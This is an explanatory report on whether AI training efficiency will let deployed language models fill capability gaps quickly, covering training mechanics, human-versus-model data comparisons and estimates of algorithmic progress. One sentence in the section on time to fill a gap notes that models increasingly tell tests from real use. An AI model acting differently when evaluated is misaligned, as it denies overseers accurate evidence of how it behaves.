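# Whether AI training will become efficient enough to fill capability gaps quickly

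## What the claim says and how to test it

Training efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) describes how few resources a system needs to reach a given level of skill. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and most stop learning once their developer releases them. Some researchers expect training to improve so much that a system already in use could pick up a missing skill within days or weeks. Others think this would take discoveries that nobody has made. The two sides disagree about particular steps in making a language model, so this section describes those steps first.

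### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them. It processes text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the developer knows which token came next and can score the prediction. This score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. Lower is better: a model that gave the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 on that token, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. The training software then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced the loss, moves the weight slightly in that direction,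 and goes on to the next batch of text.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage, repeats this over tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as securities filings drafted by lawyers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times without an example answer to copy, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights towards those that scored well. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and Patel says there are usually hundreds to thousands per task. The method only works if the model has some chance of succeeding at the start, which is why, he says, developers also pay hundreds of human experts per skill for worked examples. Improvements increasingly come from what developers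 do after pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international team of researchers.

Once a model is in use, it can draw only on its weights and its context window, the text it can take into account at once. It can improve a good deal within that window. Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, became useful after he showed it his own rewrites, and returned to their old level in the next session. This improvement within a session is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, explains that chatbots that seem to remember a user rely on stored notes. The software looks up the notes and puts them back into the window as text.

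Developers have reasons for keeping the weights fixed. A network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, so training on new material tends to overwrite the old (catastrophic forgetting). Transformer points out that if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model racism. A firm can add a small set of trainable weights (an adapter) to a frozen model, which works well for minor adjustments. To fix a larger deficiency, the developer normally has to train, test and ship another version.

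### What counts as a gap

A capability gap is a task that a system does badly and that its users or developers want it to do well. Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent, a model that operates software by itself, to enter invoices into its accounts. One supplier prints credit notes on the same form as its bills, distinguished only by a letter code in the corner, and the agent books every credit note as money the firm owes. A new clerk would stop making this mistake after being corrected once or twice, but the agent keeps making it until somebody changes its instructions or its weights.

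A gap like this can open even when the model hasn't changed. Lawinski reports in *Keeping AI on Track After Deployment* that Sean Kennedy, the security chief of an insurance services company, warned that an AI workflow can produce unexpected results when its data, its forms or the systems connected to it change. Gaps can also be much larger. One milestone Patel proposed is an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. That job contains hundreds of small peculiarities like the one about credit notes.

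The gap is filled when the agent handles credit notes that were not in its training data at an error rate the firm accepts, without getting worse at its other work. Getting the corrected examples right is weak evidence of this, because a system can memorise them.

### Computation, data and elapsed time

"Training efficiency" can refer to computation, data or elapsed time, and a gain in one doesn't necessarily bring a gain in the others. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency, is how little data it needs. Elapsed time depends on both, and on how much hardware the developer can use at once.

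A rule of thumb for pre-training ties them together:

computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about 17 days. Twenty thousand chips would finish in under nine days if the work divides evenly, but the training would use the same amount of text and arithmetic. If the developer ran the same text through the model twice, computation would double and the stock of text would stay the same. If the model came out better, the developer would have gained data efficiency by using more computation.

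Real systems can also be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* discusses EfficientZero, a game-playing program that, given two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, would probably beat a human novice given the same time. It needs little real play, but it simulates dozens of steps for each step in the real game. Patel's other example is Cursor Tab, a code editor feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It learns online, meaning that it updates its weights from its own use as the experience arrives, so little time passes between experience and improvement. But it draws on more than 400 million requests a day, all for the same task, while the building firm has only one supplier with an odd form.

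Training with less computation is the gain most easily mistaken for the others. Optimists about data efficiency often cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with a fraction of the computation. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that this shows models can learn from less data. He follows the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who credit most of the gain in capability per unit of computation to better data. If they are right, the drop in computation is weak evidence about how many credit notes the agent would need to see.

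### Four premises

The claim that training will soon fill gaps quickly rests on four premises:

1. Training is wasteful now: systems need much more data than the skill requires.
2. This will improve by a large factor.
3. The improvement will carry over to single skills that a system learns after its release.
4. Usable feedback on those skills will be available.

The fullest recent case for the claim is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its account, AI systems first become very good at AI research, then discover a learning method that needs about as little data as a person does, or less. The method also works for real jobs, and companies gather the data for them in a few months. Hardly anyone rejects all of this, and critics object to different parts.

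*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether AI training is wasteful at all. It argues that the usual comparisons set a person with years of experience against a network that starts from random numbers. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours is fine-tuning after two decades of pre-training. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the essay discusses, replied that this cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, somebody could take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add thirty hours in a car and have a competent driver, and nobody can. The essay's author granted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, so both sides accept that there is some waste and disagree about how much. Another view is that the waste is real but often harmless.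 Patel notes that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, which makes expensive training worthwhile for any common task. The expense is harder to justify for a task that only one firm has.

People disagree more sharply about whether a large improvement is coming. Forethought treats the human brain as proof that learning from far less data is possible, though it is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match the brain and also relies on other routes, such as in-context learning. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* holds that the approach behind language models is incompatible with learning a language from mere millions of tokens, and that any system that manages it will either start from a pre-trained model or use some other technique. That is a serious objection to data-efficient pre-training, but a much weaker one here, because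 the invoice agent starts from a pre-trained model. The LessWrong essay expects real gains in data efficiency but thinks they will increasingly require extra computation. Forecasts differ just as much. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic were hopeful about continual learning (learning new things over time while keeping old skills), while Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw its absence as a major bottleneck.

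A better training method would still have to work on one narrow skill, in a model that people are already using. Forethought answers by separating the trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both. Reed asks how researchers working only inside a data centre could tell a good continual-learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Patel thinks a more immediate obstacle is that models learn from few examples inside the context window but need many more when the learning has to go into the weights.

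Two replies to Patel's earlier essay make the obstacle look smaller. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the problems with podcast chores that Patel had complained about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that well-chosen examples in the context window, stored memory, tools and adapters can address many such complaints without a new learning method. If he is right, many gaps can close whether or not the third premise is true.

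Reed's strongest objection concerns feedback. He argues that for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice but no trace of the work itself, and that even an enormous gain in data efficiency achieves nothing when the relevant data do not exist. Forethought replies that a thousand people in one occupation, recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, would supply about 300 years of experience. It concedes that skills specific to one role would take longer, since the system would have to shadow the one person who has them, and that companies today expect AI suppliers never to train on their data. Reed and Forethought disagree less on the present question than they seem to, because Reed is arguing against the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything inside an isolated data centre, and he expects the missing data to come from systems in use. The clerk's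 corrections to the credit notes, for example, exist as soon as she makes them, but it is an open question whether they reach anyone who can train on them. Patel's harder cases are tasks such as winning a lawsuit or building a business, where the result may not be known for months or years.

### The time it takes to fill a gap

The premises concern different delays, which we can keep separate by writing them as terms in a simple sum. The sum is this report's own bookkeeping device, and none of the authors above uses it.

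time to fill a gap = time to notice it + (examples needed ÷ usable examples arriving per day) + training time + testing and release time

Suppose it takes ten days for someone to notice the building firm's wrong bookings (all figures here are invented). The agent needs 300 corrected documents and the firm produces four a day, so collecting them takes 75 days. Training takes one day, and testing and release take 14, for a total of 100 days. A method that needs only 30 documents would cut the total to about 33 days. One that needs three would cut it to just under 26, because the other 25 days don't depend on data efficiency. A hundredfold gain in data efficiency would make the repair about four times as fast. Making training ten times faster would save less than a day.

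The sum comes out differently for other gaps. Cursor Tab gets hundreds of millions of requests a day, so waiting for examples takes almost no time even if the method needs a great many. In Reed's case, no usable examples arrive, so the wait never ends, even if the method needs very few. When adding one sentence to the agent's instructions is enough, there is no training and hardly any release time, and the firm can fix the problem the afternoon it notices it. The sum is also optimistic because it assumes the first attempt works. If a test fails, the developer has to collect more examples or do another round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that testing is becoming harder to do well, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

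"Quickly" means that users have the repair within days or weeks of the gap appearing. The standard is this strict because new models arrive every few months anyway. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-4 led the institute's capabilities index for roughly a year from March 2023, and that the longest lead by any other model lasted a little over three months. Leads on an index are only a rough guide to how often one developer ships a model. Still, a firm that needs 100 days to repair its agent has gained little over a firm that waits in the hope that the next model will close the gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described a faster process in his reply to Patel: developers add a fine-tuning run every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work.

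A fair test of the claim would take gaps that users found after release and record when each one appeared, when somebody noticed it, how many examples the repair took and when the repair reached users. The test needs plenty of cases like the credit notes, where one firm has the problem and only a few examples arrive each day, because a sample of popular tasks would mostly measure how much data a large developer can collect.

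## How much data people and AI systems need to learn

People who call AI training wasteful usually compare the text a model is trained on with the words a person encounters while growing up. Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words over 18 years, and he uses 200 million. He divides the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model by that number and gets a ratio of nearly a million.

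A ratio of a million is near the top of the range. Dividing 200 trillion tokens by 200 million gives 1,000,000, but dividing 20 trillion by the same number gives 100,000. Developers of closed models seldom publish their totals, but some developers of open models do. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which would put the ratio between 75,000 and 200,000. Changing other assumptions changes the ratio by very different amounts.

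| Counted for the person | Counted for the model | Model's total ÷ person's total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million words by adulthood | 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |
| 200 million words by adulthood | 20 trillion tokens | 100,000 |
| The same words as 267 million tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 75,000 |
| 50 million words by age five (67 million tokens) | 20 trillion tokens | 300,000 |
| Language and all the senses, as 100 billion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 200 |
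| Sight alone by age 12, in bits | 40 trillion tokens, in bits | about 1/15 |

The ratio of AI training data to the language a person has encountered changes little whether we count words or tokens, or stop counting at age five or eighteen. Including sensory input can reduce the ratio to a few hundred or even reverse it, so that the person has received more data than the AI system.

### Senses and evolution

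The two lowest ratios come from different ways of counting people's sensory input. Patel guesses that all of it up to adulthood would amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The LessWrong essay of June 2026, which argues that most of the gap is an illusion, estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the waking hours of the first 12 years. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits of real information each, hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count a 12-year-old has taken in fifteen times as much as a model trained on that text.

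The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a child learns very little from most of those bits. Someone staring at a desk receives millions of bits a second and learns almost nothing from them. Gwern adds that training models on pictures as well as text has not much changed how quickly their errors fall as the data grow.

Blind and deaf people provide a more direct test. Patel and Steven Byrnes point out that people born without a sense are about as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that need that sense. Deaf people who sign and read probably also encounter far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence against the idea that the volume of sight and sound makes people intelligent. It doesn't show that experience outside language is useless, because a deaf and blind child still handles objects, moves around and interacts with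 other people. Byrnes also notes that a comparison that counts human vision should count the images that models train on, which the usual comparison leaves out.

Evolution is another possible source of hidden training. On this view, a newborn resembles a pre-trained model, and a fair count of its training data would include the experience of all its ancestors. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result of that training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but three billion base pairs at two bits each take up only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. A model with 5 trillion weights, his rough figure for today's largest, takes up 5 terabytes even at one byte per weight, more than 6,000 times the size of the genome.

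The human genome is too small to hold anything like a finished set of weights, but evolution could have handed down something much smaller, such as a good way of learning, a set of drives, or an expectation that the world contains solid objects and other agents. A small head start like this can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a program that starts with a general theory of how simple video games work and chooses actions partly for what they will reveal about the rules. Given ten lives per game, it solved all ten games, while the median human participant solved nine. However, its designers had to supply the theory, which covered only one narrow family of games, and a theory of bookkeeping would be much harder to write.

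Children also choose what to look at and can ask questions, which in theory reduces the data they need. Gwern isn't persuaded that this explains much, because children will happily watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game more or less at random.

### Breadth, and models trained on a child's ration of text

Some of the extra text that AI models train on gives them knowledge that no single person has. Gwern doubts that anyone alive could come close to a mediocre 2024 model on questions across so many subjects. A model that needed to know only what one eighteen-year-old knows would presumably need less text, and the BabyLM Challenge gives some idea of how much less. Teams in this research competition, which began in 2023, train small models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and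 colleagues, 2026) keeps those limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

Grammar is a good test of how much data learning takes because it requires little knowledge of the world. Children reach roughly adult grammar by five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The standard benchmark presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model in the review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's combined judgement scores 96%.

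On this benchmark, most of the gap disappears. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on vastly more text. Results on other tests were much worse. Bazin and colleagues tested how models turn statements into questions, a common example in arguments about how children learn grammar. The scores were hardly better than chance, and training on more text within the 100-million-word limit didn't help. The 2025 entries barely beat guessing on basic knowledge of the world. They also did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tasks, even after fine-tuning.

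The 2025 rules gave the models an advantage that children lack by letting them go over their text ten times. A model with 100 million words of text could therefore process a billion. The organisers of earlier rounds defended repetition by arguing that people revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think nobody has justified this. They also found little sign that children simply hear more useful sentences. One type of model scored the same on the main grammar benchmark whether it learned from 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia.

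Most of the teams are small and academic, so a well-funded developer might do better. Still, none of the 2025 entries in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner overall.

The organisers looked into replacing fine-tuning with prompts that contain no worked examples, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't develop robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal machinery for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what Patel's adult has encountered. With current methods, a model seems to need training on a lot of text before it can learn much from a handful of examples. Developers can't skip this training even if they want a less knowledgeable model, but they only have to do it once.

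### Why networks may need so much

Gwern attributes neural networks' need for so much data to their tendency to learn shortcuts. Training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces its error soonest, which early on means memorising facts and surface patterns. These work on text similar to the training data but fail on text that is less similar. A general rule fits the data better than these shortcuts only once the data includes a huge number of exceptions to them.

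Gwern suggests that brains escape this because they are enormous relative to the amount they take in, and because they forget most of it. He compares a very loose estimate of 100 trillion connections in the brain with about 0.1 trillion weights in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Part of his evidence is an effect called grokking. A small network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorises every training example and fails on new ones. Sometimes, long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training examples, it begins to get new ones right. Gwern proposes trying to provoke something similar in a model of perhaps 100 trillion weights, using a small, varied set of texts and repeated bursts of large changes to the weights, though he calls the idea speculative.

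Some BabyLM results fit Gwern's account of shortcuts. Most entries in the first round tended to follow rules about word order rather than sentence structure. In 2025, scores for forming the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to climb, which Charpentier and colleagues think may mark a shift from memorising to generalising. Neither result tests his claim about model size. Patel calculates that making models larger, with training otherwise unchanged, could reduce the data they need by only about a factor of ten, so Gwern's unusual training schedule would have to account for most of the reduction.

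### The data needed for one more skill

The comparisons so far mostly measure the total gap, the difference in how much data a person and a model need to get from nothing to general competence. The claim about filling capability gaps depends on the marginal gap, the difference in how much data they need to learn one more skill once they already know a great deal. The two gaps can differ widely. A model might need 100,000 times as much text as a person to become generally useful, and then learn to recognise a credit note from the same three examples as a new clerk.

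Patel thinks models also need much more data than people to learn each additional skill. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas developers use hundreds of experts for each skill they add to a pre-trained model. But developers may buy far more data than the minimum, because they want a skill to work reliably for millions of customers with different documents and have little reason to find out how few examples would be enough.

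His example from driving is harder to interpret. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if we add 16 years of physical experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. We can check this roughly by comparing hours. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to under 7 million hours, only about 70 times the teenager's total, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

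These figures count miles driven, and the companies may have needed far fewer to train the software. A teenager who has just passed a driving test is still a risky driver, while Waymo's cars have to drive well enough to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's network has to fit into a car computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same level. So the example compares a well-prepared beginner with a small network that lacks the beginner's background and has to drive much better. We can't infer from it how many hours a large, broadly trained model would need.

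The LessWrong essay uses mismatches like these to argue that people learn quickly mainly because of what they already know. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the visual cues that players use to recognize ladders, enemies and solid ground in a simple platform game. The time people needed to finish the game rose from less than two minutes to more than twenty. A program that learned a smaller game of the same kind from scratch did almost as well without most of these cues, because it had never relied on them.

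The essay adds that the brain may have about fifteen times as many connections as the largest model has weights, and that people rehearse actions in their imagination, which language models get little training to do. Its author expects known methods to close most of the remaining gap.

Byrnes accepts that the usual driving comparison is unfair but still thinks a general learning method is missing. He also thinks imagined practice should be counted. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million when comparing it with a person, because someone who plays chess in their head isn't learning from their surroundings at the same time.

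He accepts that such methods are useful when real data are scarce and computation is plentiful. The building firm is in that position. It has too few credit notes, and imagined ones would help if they were realistic.

The two disagree less when they discuss an actual system. The essay's author gave a roughly 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Two years is much less experience than a teenager has had in total, but nearly 600 times the thirty hours of lessons in Byrnes's example.

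By one estimate, AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, learned over 2,500 times more slowly than people. The estimate divides the program's 60,000 years of play against itself by 23 years, the time a 35-year-old would have played if they had spent two-thirds of their life on the game. The 23 years is a deliberate overestimate of human practice. The 60,000 years seems too high, because DeepMind's published training details imply about 13,300, allowing for data that the program used twice. With that figure, the ratio falls to about 580, but it rises to nearly 12,000 if we assume 10,000 hours of human practice instead of 23 years.

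AlphaStar used far more experience than a person does, but "more slowly" is also misleading because its whole self-play run took 44 days, far less time than any professional needs. Before self-play, it learned to copy moves from 971,000 human games. It had almost no other background, so it is a poor guide to the marginal gap.

### People and models learning the same new task

Several recent experiments come closer to a fair comparison by giving people and current models the same unfamiliar task. The models' weights stay fixed, so they learn only within the context window. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Both played games on a small grid of coloured objects and had to work out the rules and the goal of each game themselves.

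Most of the models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. Two programs that learned the games from scratch by reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. People eventually won 75% of the levels, the best model 65% and the smallest 11%. When people won a level again, they took a median of 32 moves. The models' medians ranged from 45 to 88, partly because some models replayed their first winning route with all its detours.

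The conditions differed for people and models. People played in a brain scanner with 60 seconds for each level, while the models read a text description of every position and received general hints about games of this type. The result still suggests that models don't always need thousands of times more experience than people.

People do better than AI models when the test asks for a fuller understanding of what they have explored. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five leading models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal, then asked them to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or plan how to reach a target. People did substantially better, which the researchers attributed to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. Those models are now at least a year old,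 and newer ones have faced similar demands in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found both patterns in a single experiment, in which people and models practised recipes in an imaginary alchemy game and chose their own goals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than people on average during practice. Most of the models scored lower than people on later tests of both familiar and new kinds of problem. People also found the new kind hard, averaging 0.15 on it and 0.64 on the familiar kind.

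The best models now learn short games with a few hidden rules about as quickly as people do, but they often learn something narrower. The credit notes are more like these games than like driving, because the agent has to learn one supplier's form and one letter code, and somebody can state the rule in a sentence. None of these experiments measured how many examples a language model needs to store a lesson in its weights. Patel thinks people and models differ most in this kind of learning, but his evidence for that is mostly what developers choose to buy.

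## How fast pre-training has become more efficient

Developers can now train a language model to a given standard with much less computation than they needed a few years ago. Published estimates of the improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because researchers disagree about the evidence, and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name, usually "algorithmic progress". Almost all of them have measured how much computation training needs, whereas the building firm's agent lacks examples.

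### Fitting a trend to published models

Researchers usually express a gain in efficiency as a multiple of computation. If a new method reaches a given score with a quarter of the computation an old method needs, its compute-equivalent gain is four. Gains since 2012 are difficult to measure because nobody trained an enormous model with that year's methods, so researchers have to estimate how well those methods would have done.

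One way to do this starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. To measure progress, they add a yearly improvement factor that makes each weight and each token count for more in later models. Suppose that, in the best fit, a weight counts for 1.5 times as much every year and a token for twice as much. Since computation is roughly proportional to N × D, reaching a given loss then takes a third as much computation as it did the year before.

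Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted formulas of this kind to more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of English text. They found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that comes to about 22,000-fold, although they warned that no gain that large appeared in their data. Over the same years, the computation that developers used grew about a million-fold.

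This became the standard figure, but it describes a period that ended before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. It is also less certain than it looked. After an update to the data, the central estimate is still threefold a year, but Anson Ho, the study's first author, gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He takes seriously Parker Whitfill's objection that the method treats all developers as having equally good software at any one time. Some have much better methods and data than others, and allowing for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

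Loss on a fixed text also leaves out much of what people want from a model. Benchmarks measure this more directly, but each is useful for only a few years before the best models reach the top score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model scores about 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

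Converting capability gains into efficiency gains requires knowing how much capability extra computation adds when the software stays the same. Researchers estimated this from families of models that one developer had trained similarly at different sizes, and attributed any further improvement to better software. For example, if tenfold more computation adds 0.5 points within a family, and a model released a year later scores 0.39 points higher with no extra computation, the efficiency gain from software is 10^(0.39 ÷ 0.5), or about sixfold.

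The main estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, but the result depends heavily on the model family. If tenfold more computation added only 0.25 points, the same improvement would imply a 36-fold gain. The confidence intervals for different families range from twofold to 50-fold a year. The main analysis used only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

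The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, then measured how fast the required computation fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted the data for each score was about 60-fold.

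Catch-up progress is a fall in the computation needed to do something that a model can already do. Frontier progress means getting better models from the largest training runs without using more computation. Catching up is often easier because the developer already knows that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of the computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the original, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation also doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best one available.

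Scher counted distilled models because developers who are catching up use them. The main analysis in the *Rosetta Stone* paper excluded them, although its appendix reports similar results with them included. Both studies used benchmarks and captured some of the gains from post-training, and their estimates were higher than that of the 2024 study, which measured only prediction.

Scher's result is fragile. His rates ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score at which he measured them. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the high figures came from two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection.

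Shah's other objections are harder to answer with a rerun. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training text, and newer models often get their scores by working through a problem at length, which moves some of the computation from training to use. He still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. Scher predicted that the computation needed to reach one particular score would fall 20-fold over the following year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

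Catch-up rates apply only to capability gaps that another model has already closed. If a leading model can do a small firm's taxes, a cheaper one may soon be able to as well. The rates don't apply to the building firm's credit notes, because no model has learned them.

### Retraining old and new methods

Researchers can avoid some of these statistical problems by training the models themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a test in which researchers added well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and calculated how much extra computation the model would have needed to reach the same loss without them.

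Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this approach to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced from 2017 onwards, and tested several smaller, later improvements. Most of these gave less than a twofold gain. Everything they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

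Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs and 29 times as efficient in somewhat larger ones. Extrapolating to the amount of computation notable models used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, added a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. With smaller improvements included, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that total.

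A few inventions that work better at larger scale can therefore look like a steady supply of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that this happens when people measure efficiency against a baseline that predates the invention, then mistake the invention's growing advantage for further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

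If this is right, efficiency will improve more slowly when developers stop increasing computation. People who train small models have also gained much less from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for models trained with 10^16 operations, ten years of better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over the same time.

However, their models had at most 29 million weights, and they extrapolated the LSTM results across about five untested orders of magnitude of computation. They also left out improvements made after 2023. They didn't count better training text either, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

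### Better text or better recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han directly tested Ho's view that much of the gain in efficiency comes from better data. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe here includes the network's design, the size of each update, and everything else about training except the text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that software had filtered for the text most likely to improve a model.

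The researchers trained models with all 49 combinations at one level of computation, and compared selected combinations at five levels, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. Each time, they varied the model's size to find the best way to split the computation between more weights and more text. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

When training with 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12.0 times as much computation. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times as much. These gains equal 1.51-fold a year for text and 1.24-fold a year for recipes.

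When Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold, which overstates the joint gain, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a text effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both findings can be true because scores don't rise by the same amount with every doubling of computation, so effects that add up in scores needn't multiply in computation.

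The experiment is good evidence that text mattered more than recipes for small models on easy questions, but its largest training budget was only 10^19 operations. One chip from the first section's example could perform that many in about seven hours, and the hypothetical model there needed 600,000 times as many. Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters less at that size. Bad text takes up a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can take in almost everything and sort it out during training. Very strict selection may even harm a large model, because so little text would be left that the model would have to go over it dozens of times.

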